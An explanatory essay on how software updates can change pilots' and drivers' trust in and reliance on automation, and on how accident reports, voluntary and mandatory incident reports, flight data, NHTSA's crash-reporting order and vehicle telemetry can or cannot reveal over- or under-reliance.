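# Measuring how operators' trust in automation changes after software updates, from incident records

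## Trust, reliance and what a software update changes

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. It concerns people such as airline pilots and car drivers, who let an automatic system do part of a job while remaining responsible for the result. With experience, they learn how much they can leave to the system. A manufacturer can change the software long after they have grown used to it, which can make what they learned out of date even though the aircraft or car looks the same.

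It is hard to find out directly whether operators rely too much or too little on a system after a software update, since nobody interviews every pilot before and after every update. Accident reports, incident reports and operating data are plentiful, but they record actions and outcomes rather than what operators believed. Anyone using them to study trust therefore has to distinguish trust, which is a belief, from reliance, which is an action, even though everyday speech treats them as the same thing.

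### Belief and behaviour

Trust is an operator's belief that the automation will do its task. Reliance is what the operator does with the automation, such as switching it on, leaving it unwatched, obeying it or overriding it. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, make the same distinction, treating trust as a psychological activity and reliance as the behaviour that expresses it. Lee and See, in their review *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust a little more exactly, as an attitude based on beliefs. They borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour. Incident records capture neither beliefs nor attitudes, so the difference between the two hardly matters to someone reading the records, but the difference between either of them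 and behaviour matters a great deal.

Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A pilot may trust the autopilot and still fly by hand because there is no time to set it up or setting it up is not worth the trouble. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect reliance. Operators' behaviour can therefore change after an update even if their trust does not.

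Liu and Hiraoka discuss a fatal crash in 2016 in which a car with driver assistance failed to detect a white truck crossing the road ahead. The driver had held the steering wheel for 25 seconds in the 37 minutes before the crash. They conclude that the driver over-trusted the system, and that may well be right. But the 25 seconds measure reliance, and they also mention another belief that would produce the same figure, which is the driver's confidence in their own ability to take over in time, whatever the car did. An update to the car might not change that confidence.

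Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis against capability on the horizontal. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it is over-trust, and below it is what they call distrust and others call under-trust. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for at least a day after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

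Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use separate terms for the behaviour. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, "disuse" is its neglect or underuse, and "use" is voluntarily switching it on or off. They call it "abuse" when a designer or manager automates a job without regard to the effects on the people who do it. Over-trust may lead to misuse and under-trust to disuse, but not necessarily, for the reasons just given. Aviation writers often use "complacency" for some mixture of the belief and the behaviour, and they dispute what it means.

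Operators' trust can also change little when a system becomes much better or much worse, which Lee and See call poor resolution. They cite studies in which some people adjusted their trust substantially as the automation changed and others adjusted it relatively little. Behaviour can change just as little. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers and could pass the sorting to an automatic aid. The proportion who used the aid did not fall after it failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the aid throughout the failure. These were simple computer tasks with no lives at stake, so the one-third figure should not be generalised far. The results are still a reason not to expect every operator to notice a change and respond to it promptly.

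### What supervising involves

At any moment, one of an airliner's two pilots is the pilot flying and the other is the pilot monitoring. *Flightpath Management* (2022), advisory guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, counts the pilot flying as flying the aircraft even when the autopilot is on. Both pilots compare what the aircraft is doing with what they expect it to do. If the pilot monitoring sees a deviation, they call it out, then suggest a correction, and finally take the controls if the deviation isn't corrected.

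Two of the FAA's examples show how much judgment supervising automation takes. In one, the pilot flying changes an entry in the flight management computer and expects a level turn to the right, but the aircraft starts rolling left and pitching up, and the pilot disconnects the autopilot at once. In the other, the aircraft sinks slightly below its approach path just as a wind-shear warning sounds and the automation switches to its escape commands, and the pilot decides to leave the equipment alone. Good supervision includes knowing when not to intervene, which a record would not capture if it counted every intervention as a success.

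Much of the work consists of keeping track of modes, the system states that determine what a given control or command will do. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) illustrates a mode error with a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. An airliner has many modes, some of which change without any action by the pilot, and mode errors there are more dangerous. Short labels on the instrument display, called flight mode annunciations, show which modes are active. The FAA recommends that pilots check them after every selection and after any distraction.

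Drivers do a version of this job when they use Level 2 driver assistance. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes Level 2 as a system that both steers and controls speed while the driver remains fully engaged in driving at all times. The engineering body SAE International states in a chart printed in *SAE Update* (2022) that you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. Cars have no second pilot and fewer modes than aircraft. A car may hold its speed and its lane, or only its speed, and a driver who mistakes the second state for the first will drift out of the lane while believing the car is steering.

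People are not good at supervising automation. The blog *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* notes that researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to attend to boring tasks. It argues that a driver supervising a system that works well soon over-trusts it and reacts more slowly when it errs. In response, carmakers monitor drivers, typically with a camera or a steering-wheel sensor. The *Driver Monitoring Principles* of Auto Innovators, the carmakers' association, would make such monitoring standard on Level 2 systems.

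### What an update can change

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). An update can make any of this information outdated, but most operators know mainly about performance, and that knowledge becomes outdated fastest. For example, a driver's two hundred uneventful commutes on last month's software may not show how the updated version will behave.

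Most obviously, an update can change what the system can do. Liu and Hiraoka mention early adaptive cruise control, which follows the car in front but cannot bring the driver's own car to a stop. Suppose an update adds stopping. A driver who still brakes by hand in every queue now relies on the system less than its new capability warrants. Another driver sees it stop smoothly behind moving traffic and assumes that it will also stop for a truck parked across the lane, which it may not. Lee and See would say that the second driver's trust lacks functional specificity, because it attaches to the whole system when only one function improved. Updates can also remove or restrict a function, and then a driver's old habits become over-reliance.

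An update may change how a system fails without increasing the number of failures. For example, lane-keeping software might switch off with a chime when the lane markings fade. An updated version might handle most faded markings but occasionally follow the wrong line without warning. It would fail less often, but a driver who had learned to wait for the chime before taking over would now be over-relying on the software.

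With warning systems, operators tend to make the opposite error and rely on them too little. Parasuraman and Riley give false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, real danger is present on 1 occasion in 10,000, and a detector catches it every time but also goes off on 1% of safe occasions. That produces about 100 false alarms for each true one. If an update cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 1 alarm in 11 is genuine, up from 1 in 101. A pilot who has learned to wait for a second sign of trouble before acting will probably keep waiting, even though the delay is now much less justified.

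When an update changes displays or controls, operators can rely on the system wrongly even if their opinion of it is sound. Suppose one pull on a stalk used to engage speed control and a second pull added steering. After an update, one pull engages both and a second cancels the steering. A driver who pulls twice out of habit and lets go of the wheel is right about how well the car steers, but wrongly believes the automated steering is on.

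An update can also change how strict the attention check is. If it shortens the interval before a hands-off warning, drivers will put their hands back on the wheel whatever they think of the system, so their reliance falls even though their trust may not have changed. Some drivers will find the warnings tiresome and stop using the feature, which looks like under-trust in the usage figures but may only be irritation. If the update makes the check more lenient, drivers could reasonably take the drop in warnings as a sign that the system now needs less watching, and they would be wrong if nothing else had changed.

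Finally, whether the manufacturer tells the operator about a change matters for all the other changes. A driver who isn't told about a new restriction will trust the system as much as before. A release note that promises "improved performance" without saying where the improvement applies can also do harm, by raising the driver's trust in all situations without evidence the driver could check.

### How updates arrive

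In aviation, the manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator that a system is still safe after a software change. The regulator can make the change compulsory by a set date, and the airline can brief or train its crews before they fly with it. This provides a regular occasion to explain what has changed, though training does not guarantee understanding. The FAA's *ACT ARC Recommendation 15-11*, from an industry committee on airline training, cites incident reports and airlines' flight data as evidence that pilots lack understanding of mode annunciations, even though these are not new.

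A car can install an over-the-air update overnight in the owner's garage, and no one tests the driver afterwards. In LSE Business Review, Koskinen, Lyyra, Mallat and colleagues describe Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 package, as never complete, because frequent updates keep changing it and the driver has to keep learning. They advise manufacturers to tell users clearly about functional updates and their implications. Drivers' own accounts of living with such changes are a different kind of evidence.

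When pilots behave differently after a version change, the cause could be the software or the training that came with it. Car software often changes without training, but drivers' behavior may also depend on whether they read about the update in the release notes or on a forum.

A rise in reliance after an update is not by itself a sign of over-trust in either case, because an improved system may deserve more reliance. Suppose a car can handle 90 of every 100 sharp bends unaided, and its driver knows this. An update raises the figure to 98. If the driver's estimate rises to 95, he or she will probably use the system more on such roads but still under-trust it by three bends in a hundred. If the estimate rises to 100, the driver over-trusts it by two. If *t* is trust and *c* is capability on the same scale, the calibration error is *t* − *c*. An update changes that error by the change in *t*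 minus the change in *c*, so it can't be calculated from *t* alone.

The driver's initial level of trust also matters. A driver who was far too wary at 70 and rose to 95 while the car improved by 8 is much better calibrated than before, even though trust rose by more than capability. A better system also doesn't justify every kind of reliance. If it handles 98 bends in 100, it may make sense to switch it on more often, but not to stop watching it, and a Level 2 driver has the same duty to supervise after the update as before. Real records are harder to work with than these figures because they contain reliance rather than trust, and seldom on the same scale as capability. Even so, the right comparison to attempt for any update is whether reliance changed by more or less than capability.

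## Defining over-trust and under-trust so that a record can show them

Liu and Hiraoka set two conditions for over-trust: the driver trusts the system to handle a situation, and the system cannot handle it. Under-trust is the reverse, where the system could have handled the situation but the operator did not believe it would. When a car runs into a stopped truck and its driver never brakes, the crash is good evidence that the system could not handle the situation, but much weaker evidence about what the driver believed.

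Nobody in the car can judge at the time whether the driver trusts the system too much or too little, because the driver does not fully know the system's limits and the system cannot measure what the driver believes. Liu and Hiraoka leave that judgement to an observer that later has information about both, such as the driver looking back or a monitoring system that tracked driver and car. An analyst with an incident file is in a similar position, but usually knows far more about the car than about the driver.

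Researchers often skip this difficulty. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) begin *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* by naming over-trust as a leading cause of recent crashes, including a fatal Tesla crash in Florida and an Uber crash in Arizona. Their own experiment shows that inferring over-trust from a crash requires much more information. They showed 42 students ten videos of an automated car that either coped every time or failed every time, then twenty more in which it was right 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. The students' stated trust quickly adjusted to the car's accuracy, whichever ten videos they had seen first, but their choices about taking over still depended on those first ten. Real drivers may respond differently from students watching videos. The researchers knew exactly how capable the car was and could ask about trust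 after every video, whereas an incident file records only behaviour, usually on one occasion.

### What an optimal observer would miss

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that calling an operator complacent implies he or she watched too little, which requires a standard for how much watching is enough. Their standard is an optimal observer, who divides attention in the best possible way among everything that needs it. An operator is complacent only if he or she checks the automation less often than the optimal observer would. A missed event doesn't prove complacency, because even an optimal observer cannot look everywhere at once and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their further objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system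 design.

A small model makes the argument concrete. A pilot has several displays to watch and looks at one of them every *T* seconds. Errors appear on it at random, at a rate *λ*, and each stays correctable for a time that varies exponentially around an average of *m* seconds. If *T* is short compared with *m*, the pilot misses a fraction of about *T*/(2*m*). With a look every 20 seconds and an average of 200 seconds to put things right, that is about 5%. Looking more often would reduce the fraction but take time from the other displays. If each look costs *c* and each missed error costs *C*, the cost per second is

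*c*/*T* + *λCT*/(2*m*),

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*mc*/(*λC*)).

If an update makes errors a quarter as frequent, the best interval between looks doubles to 40 seconds. A pilot who looks exactly as often as the calculation recommends then misses about 10% of errors instead of 5%, but half as many errors in total.

Other models lead to different conclusions. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* examines a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and finds that the best monitoring strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. By that standard, people working with automation whose reliability was constant and high monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a reliable system had made them complacent.

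The economists Mackowiak and Wiederholt (2011), in *Inattention to Rare Events*, model people who can process only a limited amount of information. These people are unprepared for an event if it is improbable and requires a response unrelated to the one that suits normal times. Having to brake hard for a truck that the car has failed to detect fits this description well. The parallel is only partial, because the model also requires each person's best action to depend on what others do, an assumption that suits a financial crisis better than driving.

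Whether looking away counts as over-trust also depends on which competing tasks the coder accepts as reasons for it. A pilot who looks away from the mode display to check for traffic is doing necessary work. A Level 2 driver who looks away to read a message may value the message but has a duty to watch the road, so the coder shouldn't accept the message as an excuse.

### The dispute over "complacency"

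The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential incident reports from American pilots, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron). This definition combines a mood, a belief and a lapse of attention, but a typical file contains evidence only of the lapse.

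Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept itself. They argue that it substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it has nothing to do with. They want researchers to put less weight on uncertain states of mind and study the characteristics of performance instead.

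Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008. They defended situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation, citing a large body of experiments to argue that researchers can measure all three. This is a good defense of trust. If a researcher measures trust before a failure and correctly predicts who will miss the failure, then trust is more than another name for missing it. But the main target of the 2004 paper was complacency, which is less clearly a single measurable thing.

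In an experiment described in Gawron's review, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 undergraduates a questionnaire about their potential for complacency, then had them monitor an automated system while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students with high scores did worse at the monitoring, but they also did worse at the tracking, where there was no automation to trust. Scores on the questionnaire correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and 0.7 with everyday mental slips. The questionnaire may therefore have measured general inattentiveness as much as any attitude to machines.

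Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat attention as central and complacency as the product of the person, the situation and the automation together. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, disagrees. He repeats John Flach's objection that the reasoning is circular, because complacency is used to explain a loss of situation awareness and that loss is then used as evidence of complacency. Dekker accuses American investigators of this circularity in their report on a crew who took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, when 49 people died. He adds that "loss of situation awareness" is only the difference between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now. He also describes a criminal case in which prosecutors treated that loss as negligence, so a coder's choice of label can have consequences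 beyond the statistics.

The relabelling criticism mostly holds for incident files. The 2008 reply relies on measurements that researchers can make in experiments, but pilots don't fill in trust questionnaires just before an incident. If the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed something, calling the pilot complacent adds no information.

Some files do contain evidence of what people believed that is independent of the outcome. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015, when a team of track workers walked back to their site after lunch without having the line closed to trains. They had made a similar walk earlier without incident and assumed there would be no problem. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor. The case didn't involve automation, but the earlier walk and the workers' own account are the kind of evidence a coder should look for.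 The account is weaker evidence than the walk, since people may reconstruct their assumptions after a fright.

Operators also often fail to monitor automation for reasons other than over-trust. Gawron reports an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 ASRS incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category.

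Operators can fail to counteract an automated function without trusting it if they don't know it exists. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the aircraft into a dive. They write that nobody had made pilots or airlines aware of the software.

### Relying too much and relying at the wrong moments

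An operator may follow a system too often, or may follow it a sensible number of times but on the wrong occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to separate these errors. They consider a person who has his or her own judgement and an automated recommendation, and who must choose between them when they differ. The reliance level is the fraction of those disagreements in which the person follows the system:

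*γ* = Pr(person follows the system | person and system disagree).

They compare this with the reliance level of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses the option with the best expected result. A person over-relies if their *γ* is higher than that level and under-relies if it is lower. Many studies instead count every acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, so a sensible decision counts as an error whenever it turns out badly.

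In an invented example, a warning system issues 100 warnings to act when the pilot's own judgement is to do nothing. A second instrument supports 50 of the warnings, and 40 of those are right. The other 50 have no support, and 5 of those are right. Each correct decision scores one point, so always ignoring the warnings scores 55 and always following them scores 45. A rational pilot follows only the supported warnings, which scores 40 + 45 = 85, so the appropriate reliance level is 50%.

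Suppose Anna follows all 50 supported warnings and 20 unsupported ones, and scores 69. Ben follows 40 of the supported warnings and 10 unsupported ones, and scores 71 on average. Their scores are close, even though Anna over-relies on the system and Ben follows the right number of warnings but sometimes the wrong ones.

Guo and colleagues measure each loss as a share of what a person could gain by combining the two sources of advice well. Here that gain is the rational score *R* minus the best fixed policy *R*₀, or 85 − 55 = 30. If *B* is the person's actual score and *R*ₘ is the best score possible at that person's own reliance level, then

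reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ)/(*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

Anna's reliance loss is 16/30, or 0.53, and her discrimination loss is zero. Ben's reliance loss is zero, and his discrimination loss is 14/30, or 0.47.

A score for aviation safety should weight each decision by the harm a wrong choice would do. Nine in ten unsupported warnings are false, but a rational pilot still follows them if ignoring a genuine warning does more than nine times as much harm as a needless manoeuvre. A pilot who ignores one is then under-relying, even if nothing happens afterwards.

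When Guo and colleagues reanalysed published experiments, the distinction changed the interpretation of some results. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system, and the researchers suspected that explanations of the advice had caused over-reliance. People did follow the advice more often than was rational, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, participants would have done better by always following the system, because it was much better at the task than they were. Accepting a wrong recommendation was therefore often part of a good policy.

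After a software update, a driver may use the system a reasonable amount but no longer know which roads it handles badly. A general warning against over-trust would not help that driver much, whereas a description of where the new version fails might.

Nobody could calculate these losses from an ordinary incident file, because the method requires the operator's own judgement from before the system gave its advice, and records of uneventful occasions as well as bad ones. It also assumes a choice between two options, whereas a driver can brake a little or just grip the wheel. A coder can still use the method's standard and judge the operator's decision by the information available at the time and by how serious the possible mistakes would have been.

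### Why the crash rate is not enough

Judging individual crashes well still would not show whether supervision changed after an update, because the update also changes how often operators need to step in. Let *M* be the exposure in millions of miles, *N* the number of occasions on which the car would crash unless the driver intervened, and *K* the number of those on which the driver did not intervene in time. Then *K*/*M* = (*N*/*M*) × (*K*/*N*), or in words:

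crash rate = occasions needing intervention per million miles × missed-intervention share.

This is always true if the crash rate includes only crashes of this kind. It would exclude, for example, a crash in which a car stopped at a red light is hit from behind by another car. The following figures are invented.

| | Occasions needing intervention per million miles | Missed-intervention share | Crashes per million miles |
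|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| After the update, case A | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| After the update, case B | 10 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

In case A, the software improved but crashes rose by half, because drivers missed three times the share of occasions. An analyst who had only the crash rate would probably blame the software. In case B, crashes fell by a quarter although supervision worsened, and the same analyst would see no reason to look at the drivers. When an update halves the number of occasions, the crash rate falls as long as the missed share stays below 0.02, double its old value.

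A presentation published by NASA gives some reason to expect the share to rise. It describes a general pattern in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and it links the poor human response to failures to a loss of situation awareness. The presentation compares degrees of automation rather than software versions, so applying it to updates is an extrapolation.

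The missed share may also rise because failures are harder or develop faster. Suppose that before the update, 15 of the 20 occasions were easy, and drivers missed 0.5% of them, while 5 were hard, and drivers missed 2.5% of them. That gives 0.075 + 0.125 = 0.20 crashes. If the update removes ten of the easy occasions and drivers stay as alert as before, there are 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.15 crashes on 10 occasions, a missed share of 0.015, which matches case B. Case A is harder to explain this way. Even if all ten remaining occasions were hard, the share would be only 0.025, so either drivers responded worse or the new failures were harder than the old hard ones.

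Pilots with other displays to watch have a further excuse for missing errors. Under the square-root rule above, halving the number of errors would raise the share that an optimal observer misses from 0.01 to about 0.014.

To separate these explanations, an analyst has to compare failures of similar difficulty, for example by how long each hazard was visible, which NHTSA has measured for some crashes. Often the analyst cannot calculate the missed share, because drivers who brake in time rarely file reports, which leaves *N* unknown. Crashes are also so rare that chance can produce differences this large. Under-trust is even harder to find in a crash rate, because a driver who takes over needlessly usually arrives safely.

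### Four questions for a coder

A coder can put the same four questions to every file, whether the operator did too little or stepped in too soon.

1. What could the system do in this situation? The answer should refer to the software version that was running and draw on its documentation, tests or other events where possible. One failure shows that the system failed once, and it may normally have coped.
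2. What did the operator do? This covers whether the operator had engaged the system, was watching it, and obeyed or overrode it, and when.
3. What would a well-calibrated operator have done? This imaginary person knows the system's limits but has the same duties, the same information and the same few seconds. If he or she would probably have missed the hazard too, the file is not evidence of over-reliance.
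4. What other explanation fits? Candidates include distraction, fatigue, a confusing display, a function nobody had told the operator about, and confidence in one's own ability to take over in time.

The coder can record over-reliance if the operator relied on the system more than a well-calibrated operator would have, and under-reliance if the operator relied on it less. To record over-trust or under-trust, the coder also needs evidence of what the operator believed that doesn't come from the outcome, such as testimony or earlier behaviour, and there must be no other explanation that fits equally well.

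In the fatal 2016 truck crash that Liu and Hiraoka discuss, a well-calibrated driver would have supervised the car much more closely, so a coder can fairly record over-reliance. Over-trust probably caused it, but self-confidence could also explain it. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet crashed near Miami after its crew, busy with a faulty landing-gear light, did not notice that the aircraft was descending. Gawron gives this crash as an example of task distraction, so a coder should record a monitoring failure with distraction as the most likely cause and leave the entry for trust blank.

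## Choosing the records

No single kind of record contains everything a coder needs to answer those four questions. An accident report may reconstruct a pilot's last minutes second by second, but it covers one flight out of millions. An airline's own data covers nearly every flight but doesn't show where the pilots were looking.

A useful record shows what the operator did and identifies the software version. It also comes with a measure of exposure, meaning the number of miles, flight hours or alerts over which incidents could have occurred. The analyst also needs to know who decides which events are included, because that person may change their criteria around the time of an update.

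The table compares the main records on these points. Two American agencies supply much of the material on cars: NHTSA, which can order recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations.

| Record | What the operator did | Software version | Exposure | Who decides what gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accident reports | In detail | Often, if relevant | No | Investigators, mainly by severity |
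| ASRS voluntary reports | In the reporter's words | Rarely | No | The person reporting |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Briefly | Rarely | No | A legal list, and those who apply it |
| Airline flight data monitoring | Control inputs and modes | From maintenance records | Yes | The airline |
| Radar recordings | The aircraft's path | By matching aircraft to equipment | Yes, within coverage | The radar's coverage |
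| NTSB car crash investigations | In detail | Usually, with the maker's help | No | The NTSB |
| NHTSA defect files | In detail for some crashes | Sometimes | Rarely public | NHTSA, from complaints and reports |
| Standing General Order reports | Briefly | A field that makers may redact | No | Legal thresholds, and what the maker knows |
| Event data recorders | Last seconds of speed, pedals and steering | Not required | No | The force of the crash |
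| Manufacturer telemetry | Engagement, warnings, sometimes gaze | Yes, in principle | Yes, but private | The maker, the signal and the owner's consent |
| California disengagement reports | That a test driver took over, and why | No | Yes, test miles | The testing company |

### Aviation

Accident investigators have the flight data recorder, the cockpit voice recorder and often the crew's own account, so their records are the most likely in aviation to contain evidence of what pilots believed, such as a remark that the autopilot will level the aircraft off. But investigators choose cases mainly for their severity, and there are very few of them. A single report can show that a certain kind of misplaced reliance happens, and perhaps that a new display encouraged it, but not that the problem became more common.

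There are far more ASRS reports. NASA has run the system for the FAA since 1976, and pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has a good reason to report it, especially if a controller noticed. A pilot who stopped watching the instruments for ten minutes without consequences has much less reason, and one who never noticed the lapse has none. Reports of under-trust are probably even rarer, because needlessly disconnecting an autopilot is seldom a violation.

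NASA warns users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) that voluntary reports cannot be used to estimate how often something happens. The number of reports is the number of events, multiplied by the share that crews notice and the share of those that they report. Suppose 1,000 mode errors occur in a year, and crews notice half of them and report a tenth of what they notice, which gives 50 reports. The next year, after a software update and a training course about modes, crews notice 60% and report 15% of those. Reports rise by 80%, to 90, although crews made the same number of errors. ASRS narratives are still valuable for finding out how pilots misunderstood a new version. However, the public database usually gives the aircraft type and month but not the software version, so researchers have to find the version in the narrative or another source.

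Mandatory reporting leaves people less choice about whether to report an event. In the European Union, a 2014 regulation requires pilots, controllers and others to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours. They still have to notice the event and judge that it belongs on the list, and their reports are often short. These reports are better suited to studying obvious events, such as a resolution advisory from the collision avoidance system, than lapses of attention.

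Flight data monitoring, which Americans call flight operational quality assurance, is the best source for measuring reliance. An airline copies recorded data from its routine flights and runs software that flags unusual events. It can count the hours with the autopilot on, or the seconds between an alert and the pilot's response, and divide by all the flights it monitored. Its maintenance records should show which software each aircraft carried that day. But the data show control inputs without the reasons for them, so a pilot who waits deliberately looks the same as one who wasn't paying attention. Outsiders can seldom get the data, because airlines are reluctant to share them and agreements with pilots' unions limit their use.

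Radar recordings don't depend on pilots choosing to report or airlines choosing to share data. Ground stations can receive a message from an aircraft when its collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory, and an analyst can compare the instruction with the path the aircraft then flew. Radar studies can therefore measure compliance, but not the reason for it. A pilot who ignored the instruction may have distrusted it or may have had the other aircraft in sight.

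### The Standing General Order

The largest public collection of reports on crashes involving Level 2 systems comes from an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. Manufacturers named in the order must report a crash on a public road if the Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They must do so within five days of learning of the crash. The requirement covers only crashes that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

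Until June 2025, a Level 2 crash also qualified if a vehicle needed towing. The amended order keeps that criterion only for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task. Contrary to the order's wording, the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) still lists towing as a Level 2 criterion after that date.

The file includes crashes in which the automation was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may have taken over 20 seconds before impact. The order also counts rejected attempts to switch the system on as engagement, so the automation may not have been on at all. NHTSA justifies the 30-second window as allowing for the handover between car and driver and for possible mode confusion. The file is therefore useful for studying mode confusion, but a coder has to establish separately whether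 the driver or the automation was in control at impact.

NHTSA's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) announced that the agency would keep the order in its current form while planning to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA had received fourteen comments, many proposing changes. It declined to add fleet mileage, saying that the order was an early-warning mechanism and not designed for normalised comparisons. It also declined to require reports of near misses and successful automated interventions. The file therefore lacks both the miles driven and the occasions when a driver stepped in and prevented a crash, so calculating a crash rate or a missed-intervention share requires data from elsewhere.

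The form's "automation feature version" field is of limited use for identifying software releases. The order describes its content as a trade name or other designator, so a product name might satisfy it even if several releases had carried that name. Manufacturers are not required to update the field when they learn something new. It is also one of three fields that they may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the narrative and the field recording whether the car was within its operational design domain, the conditions its maker designed the system for.

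NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that carries the data, gives no figure for how often manufacturers redact the software version. The downloadable file marks each redaction, so an analyst can count them for each manufacturer before relying on the field. The file gives the month of each crash but not the day, and it omits the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. If a manufacturer redacts the version and releases an update mid-month, outside analysts can't tell from the file which software was running in each of that month's crashes.

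Manufacturers have to report only the crashes they know about. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer testing organisation, objected in its comment that this lets companies avoid reporting by not collecting the relevant data. NHTSA replied that a manufacturer can learn of a crash from any source, including news reports, customers and lawsuits. That is correct but only partly answers the objection, because a manufacturer without crash telemetry may never learn of a crash from any of these sources.

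Manufacturers differ widely in how many crashes they report and how they learn of them. The NTSB counted 2,439 reports from Tesla between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, and 35 from Ford. Telemetry was the source for 83% of Tesla's reports, whereas Ford's telemetry programs did not transmit airbag deployment. Ford learned of one fatal crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of another about a month later when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. The difference in totals therefore doesn't measure how wisely Tesla and Ford drivers rely on their cars. It is safer to compare one manufacturer's reports over time, provided that its ways of learning about crashes stay the same.

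### What the car records and what the manufacturer receives

What an analyst can learn about a crash depends on which device's data they have, as one of those Ford crashes shows. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 miles per hour and killed the other car's driver. The Ford's event data recorder, part of the airbag system, recorded a steady speed, no braking and no evasive steering in the last five seconds before impact. It did not record that BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, was on, because the federal rule on event data recorders does not require any data about Level 2 systems. To an analyst with only that recorder's data, the crash would look like an ordinary rear-end collision caused by an inattentive driver.

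A separate module for the driver-facing camera showed that he had been glancing back and forth between the windscreen and the central display, with much longer looks at the display. The same module classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, because short glances at the road reset its distraction timer. A coder who saw only that classification would have badly misjudged the driver's behaviour. One of Ford's telemetry programs had recorded two warnings to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. Another program's data stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and the module meant to record BlueCruise stored nothing about it.

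The NTSB also identified the car's software, down to the manufacturer's version code, and established that it was the latest available. That is unusually good evidence, but getting it took a full federal investigation. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was running. It has since asked NHTSA to require event data recorders on new Level 2 cars to store data about the system, and to require telemetry that notifies manufacturers of reportable crashes.

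Even extensive telemetry can miss most crashes. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. Its report, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), found that Tesla received data mostly from crashes in which a pyrotechnic device had fired, such as an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or the mechanism that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Only 18% of police-reported crashes in the US in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. The car also needed a mobile signal and an antenna that survived the impact to send the data. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's telemetry had missed.

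Tesla knows about more than 18% of its crashes, because a pretensioner can fire without an airbag and some owners complain to the company directly. But the 18% figure does show that a count based on deployments covers only a minority of crashes, the severe ones, and an update can change the size of that minority. Suppose drivers fail to intervene in time, and crash, 100 times before an update and 100 times after it. The new version brakes slightly before impact, so airbags deploy in 20 of the crashes instead of 40. The telemetry count halves, although drivers are supervising the car as badly as before. Tesla's published crash rates, which it typically expresses as miles per pyrotechnic deployment, can be distorted in the same way.

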